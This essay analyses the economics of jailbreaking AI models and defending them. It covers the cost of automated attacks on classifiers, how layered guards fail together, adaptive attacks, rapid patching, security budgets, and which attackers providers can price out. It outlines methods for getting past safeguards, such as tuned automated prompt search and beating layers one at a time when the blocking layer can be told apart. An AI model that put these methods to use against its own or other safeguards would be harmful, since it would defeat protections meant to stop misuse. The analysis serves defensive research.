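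The cost of labour matters even more than the price of queries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed months of research before its automated search could break Anthropic's classifiers with $330 of queries. Three months of one person's time at $50 an hour would cost about $26,000. An outsider repeating the whole project would save about $300 if queries became ten times cheaper, but more than $23,000 if AI could do the research at a tenth of the cost.

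To keep deterring the same people, a provider has to raise the price of a jailbreak as jailbreaks become more valuable. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that the length of hacking tasks models could finish alone, measured by the time an expert would need, doubled about every eight months up to 2025. If the value of a jailbreak grew at that rate, it would be 2.8 times as high after a year. If attempts also became ten times cheaper, the provider would have to cut their success rate 28-fold in that year.

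Task length is a rough measure of value, but hacking ability has kept growing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing hackers) that the Institute has built so far.

### Adding layers

Providers usually try to lower the success rate by putting several safeguards in a row. If the safeguards fail independently, an attack gets past all of them with probability

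**p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

Three layers that each miss one attack in ten together let through one in a thousand. A fourth layer of the same quality cuts that to one in ten thousand, which exactly offsets a tenfold fall in the price of attempts.

But layers often share weaknesses. Suppose each layer still misses 10 percent of attacks, but 2 percent of attacks get past every layer, perhaps because the layers were all trained on similar examples. Three layers then let through 2.05 percent of attacks, and a fourth reduces that only to 2.00 percent, so the provider pays for another layer that stops almost no additional attacks.

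In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) measured how well defences work in combination. They collected 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tried five representative attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. An input guard is a classifier that reads the question, and an output guard reads the question and answer together. The table shows how much of the original attack success remained. The column for independent failures shows how much would remain if the parts of a combination failed independently, calculated by multiplying their separate figures.

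| Combination | Each part alone | If failures were independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three output guards | 29% to 33% | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| Three input guards | 20% to 46% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Two input guards, then two output guards | 18% and 16% for the pairs | 2.9% | 5.4% |

The three output guards let through about four times as much as independent guards would have. The other two combinations came within about a factor of two of that baseline, so mixing different kinds of check seems to work better than adding more of the same kind. The comparison is rough, because each figure is an average over several attacks, and a request counts as broken if any of up to 80 attempts worked.

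Luo and Han's smallest recommended combination uses guard models with 7 billion parameters in total and leaves 13.3 percent of attack success. Their strongest uses 43 billion and leaves 2.6 percent, so six times as much memory cuts the remaining success to a fifth. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the strongest combination also refused 8 percent of a set of harmless questions that look suspicious, compared with 1.2 percent for the smallest. These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because Luo and Han picked attacks that worked well on unguarded models and didn't adapt them to the guards.

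Layers also protect less when attackers can tell which one stopped them. Suppose each of three layers lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked an attempt needs a million attempts on average to beat all three, but one who can tell, and can solve the layers one after another, needs about 300. The Institute's testers benefited from this kind of separation because they aimed their search only at the classifier and dealt with the model's own refusals separately, which they found much easier. A provider could give the same reply whichever layer blocks a query, but that would make it harder for honest developers to work out what went wrong.

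### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong only because nobody has yet designed an attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

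Three of the four kinds of attack were automated, and two of those used a language model to propose prompts and improve them based on their scores. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 people. Two of the defences, which arrange a model's instructions to keep it on the user's task, had allowed as few as 1 percent of stock attacks. The automated search beat both more than 95 percent of the time. In terms of c / p, an attacker who had needed 100 attempts now needed about one.

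The results from Nasr and colleagues are strong evidence against trusting a defence that has faced only old attacks. They are weaker evidence about the price of breaking a defence, because the team assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power and didn't measure how much the attacks used. The team also tested each defence by itself.

Some argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. That is a sensible standard in cryptography, but it may be too strict for economics. Eight processors at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost $576 for the day. A criminal group could easily afford that, but most people who want a chatbot to write something rude would give up.

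According to the same paper, automated attacks were still slow and expensive in late 2025, and expert humans routinely did better. One well-known method makes 256,000 queries to produce a single attack. The UK AI Security Institute's search, published in 2026, was the first fully automated attack known to beat Anthropic's classifiers. It raised the average score on a set of harmful biology questions from 0 to 25.5 percent, or to 68 percent with further work on the prompts. It reached 75.6 percent against OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5.

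Random search had failed even against basic classifiers. One of the Institute's two main ideas made its method about five times faster, so a good idea can lower the cost of an attack much more suddenly than cheaper tokens can. But ideas that are hard to use spread slowly. A researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the method, even with the Institute's help.

### How long experts need

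The best evidence that defenders can make attacks more expensive is that the time the Institute's experts needed rose 40-fold, from ten minutes to seven hours, between models released six months apart. If that trend continued, it would easily offset a tenfold fall in the cost of attempts.

The 40-fold rise probably won't continue everywhere. UK AISI measured it only for biological misuse, and only between two models. Davies reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biology but ten minutes for other harmful content. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, so better safeguards don't seem to come automatically with smarter models, and a provider gets resistance in the areas where its engineers work on it.

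The newer results on hacking requests are less encouraging. The Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. At $50 an hour, that comes to $300 of labour. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

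The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the Institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working during long hacking tasks and didn't seem to make the model worse at them. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the Institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

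The hours testers need to break a model are an imperfect measure of its defenses because the testers improve too. If a team with two more years of experience still needs six hours, the newer model may well be harder for everyone else to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,500 ready-made attacks, which suggests that OpenAI has shut out people who rely on known techniques but not skilled attackers.

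### Patching and thinking longer

The time to a first jailbreak matters less if the provider can block it quickly. In *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper, Peng, Michael and colleagues took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many variations of it, and trained a classifier on them. This cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of related strategies not in its training data by a factor of more than 15.

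A defence that cut the success rate of attempts 15-fold would more than cancel a tenfold fall in their price. But the provider must see the jailbreak first, so this defence works best against attacks that many people share. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have built specific defences against the Institute's automated search, but the search can be run again to look for any remaining weakness.

A model can also use more computing to resist an attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), OpenAI researchers varied both the strength of the attacks and how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although OpenAI hadn't trained them against those attacks. Extra reasoning helped much less where the rules left it unclear whether a request was allowed,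 presumably because a model can't work out a rule that nobody has settled.

Extra reasoning is a problem for defenders' budgets if every query gets it. Another 500 tokens on Fable 5.2 cost 2 cents at list price. If one query in 100,000 is hostile, that comes to $2,000 for each hostile query. If a cheap check first picked out 5.5 percent of traffic for longer reasoning, the extra tokens would cost $110 for each hostile query.

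Defenders can automate their work as attackers do, and they have some advantages. A provider can run an attack program against its own model without losing accounts, and look inside the model to see why an attack worked. But the provider has to fix most of what it finds, and a single jailbreak it missed is enough for an attacker.

### How much is it worth spending?

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland, offered a rule for security budgets in 2002. In their model, a breach costs L and happens with probability v if the company spends nothing. Spending z reduces the probability to S(z), and the company wants to minimise

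**z + S(z) × L**

For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss v × L.

The limit is easy to derive if each additional dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that S(z) = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. When defence is worth paying for at all, the best amount is ln(kvL) / k. With x = kvL, this is a fraction

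**ln(x) / x**

of the expected loss. The fraction is largest when x equals e, and its value there is 1/e.

In the earlier example, expected harm was $300 million before any spending on safeguards, and each $10 million spent halved it. The provider bore $30 million of the initial $300 million. By this formula, the provider should spend $10.6 million for its own benefit, or 35 percent of its initial expected loss. The best amount for everyone together is $43.8 million, or 15 percent of the total initial expected harm.

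If cheaper attacks make defence half as effective, so that halving the harm takes $20 million, the level of spending that is best for everyone rises to about $68 million. But the level that is best for the provider falls to $1.1 million, because the first dollar it spends now saves it only $1.04. A provider that considers only its own losses may therefore cut its spending when the public needs it to spend more. Gordon and Loeb noticed something similar within a single company, which may do better to neglect its most vulnerable information if protecting it costs too much.

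Gordon and Loeb's 37 percent limit assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each dollar buys less protection than the one before. That may not hold for jailbreaks. In the earlier example with two models, the first $10 million of hardening prevented no harm, while the second $10 million prevented $40.5 million of the $50 million expected loss. Spending the full $20 million was clearly worthwhile, although it was 40 percent of the expected loss. Jan Willemson later showed that the limit can fail even under their original assumptions, with an example in which a company should spend up to half of its expected loss.

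The model also treats the threat as fixed, but attackers respond to what a provider does. Nobody has a reliable estimate of L for a biological attack. The rule is a useful warning against spending a dollar to save a dollar, but Anthropic and OpenAI can't use it to set their safeguards budgets.

### Which attackers can a provider price out?

Whether a provider keeps up depends on the attacker's budget, which these rough assumptions illustrate:

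| Attacker | Assumed budget | Effect of strong safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | $300 and a few evenings | Usually too expensive to beat |
| Criminal group | $50,000 | Worth beating if the jailbreak earns enough before a patch |
| Rival laboratory | Millions of dollars | Bulk copying becomes expensive, but a few thousand examples don't |
| State | No practical limit | Some delay |

Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly for people near the top of the table. The Institute describes these attackers as less skilled, with smaller query budgets and less time to develop attacks. The price of an attack can probably keep rising for them, because a provider can block each technique that becomes common. The greatest danger is that someone turns a difficult attack into a program that anyone can run. Its users would then pay only for queries and accounts, and the months of research needed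 to develop the attack would no longer protect the model.

It is harder to predict whether defenders can keep up with criminal groups. If a jailbreak costs $30,000 to find and earns $5,000 a week, it pays for itself after six weeks. Faster patching could make the jailbreak unprofitable even if finding it became somewhat cheaper, but not for a group planning a single large theft.

A rival laboratory that wants to distill a model rarely needs a jailbreak, because nearly every query already succeeds (p is close to 1). Cheaper attack software therefore makes little difference, and the provider has to raise the price of accounts or make the answers less useful.

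A state can afford to break any realistic safeguard. It could also try to steal the model's parameters and run the model without classifiers, so spending more on classifiers is pointless unless the provider also protects the parameters.

### What free models do to the price

A jailbreak is worth no more to an attacker than what it adds over free open-weight models. Suppose a criminal group could earn $100,000 a month with a jailbroken frontier model and $70,000 with the best open-weight one. The jailbreak is then worth at most $30,000 a month. If it costs $66,000 in banned accounts, it has to last more than two months to break even. If a better open-weight model lets the group earn $90,000 a month without the jailbreak, the jailbreak has to last nearly seven months.

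The best open-weight models are only months behind closed models at hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI also reports that Kimi K3, a more recent open-weight model, trailed the leading American closed models in a joint British and American assessment. Davies reports that open-weight models are also about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

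Safeguards on a particular model matter most until free models can do the same things, which currently takes about five and a half months for hacking. If attempts become ten times cheaper each year, they become a little under three times cheaper in that period. To keep the cost of a successful attack from falling during those months, the provider therefore only has to cut the success rate to a little over a third of its starting level. It then faces the same task with its next model.

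A narrower gap between closed and open-weight models also makes safeguards less valuable, because they delay misuse for less time. A six-month delay could be very useful to software companies, which can use the guarded model to find and fix flaws before criminals get an equally good one. It would be much less useful against a biological weapon if the vaccine took years to develop. In that case, strong safeguards on closed models would achieve little in the long run unless developers of open-weight models also kept the dangerous abilities out of theirs.

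### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

A developer whose defenses fall behind may have to delay its models, as Anthropic recently did. In September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, he disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

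In the model of the race, defenses fall behind when capabilities improve faster than safeguards. A classifier that is good enough for today's language model may be too weak for the next one, even if attacks haven't become cheaper, because a jailbreak of the next model is worth more.

The pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The company plans to use that delay to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows users' intentions and human values. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it.

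Anthropic hasn't said what the release pause costs. If a new model would have raised its sales by 5 percent, each month of delay would cost about $270 million in sales at July's rate of $65 billion a year. Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, but this is only weak evidence that investors didn't expect a serious loss from the pause, because the essay also contained other news.

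Anthropic was probably not short of money. It could buy more computing for its classifiers almost at once, and the newest ones cost only about 1 percent as much as running a large model, but improving them takes research. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. At an assumed $1 million each, 100 people would cost $100 million a year, less than the estimated loss from two weeks of delay.
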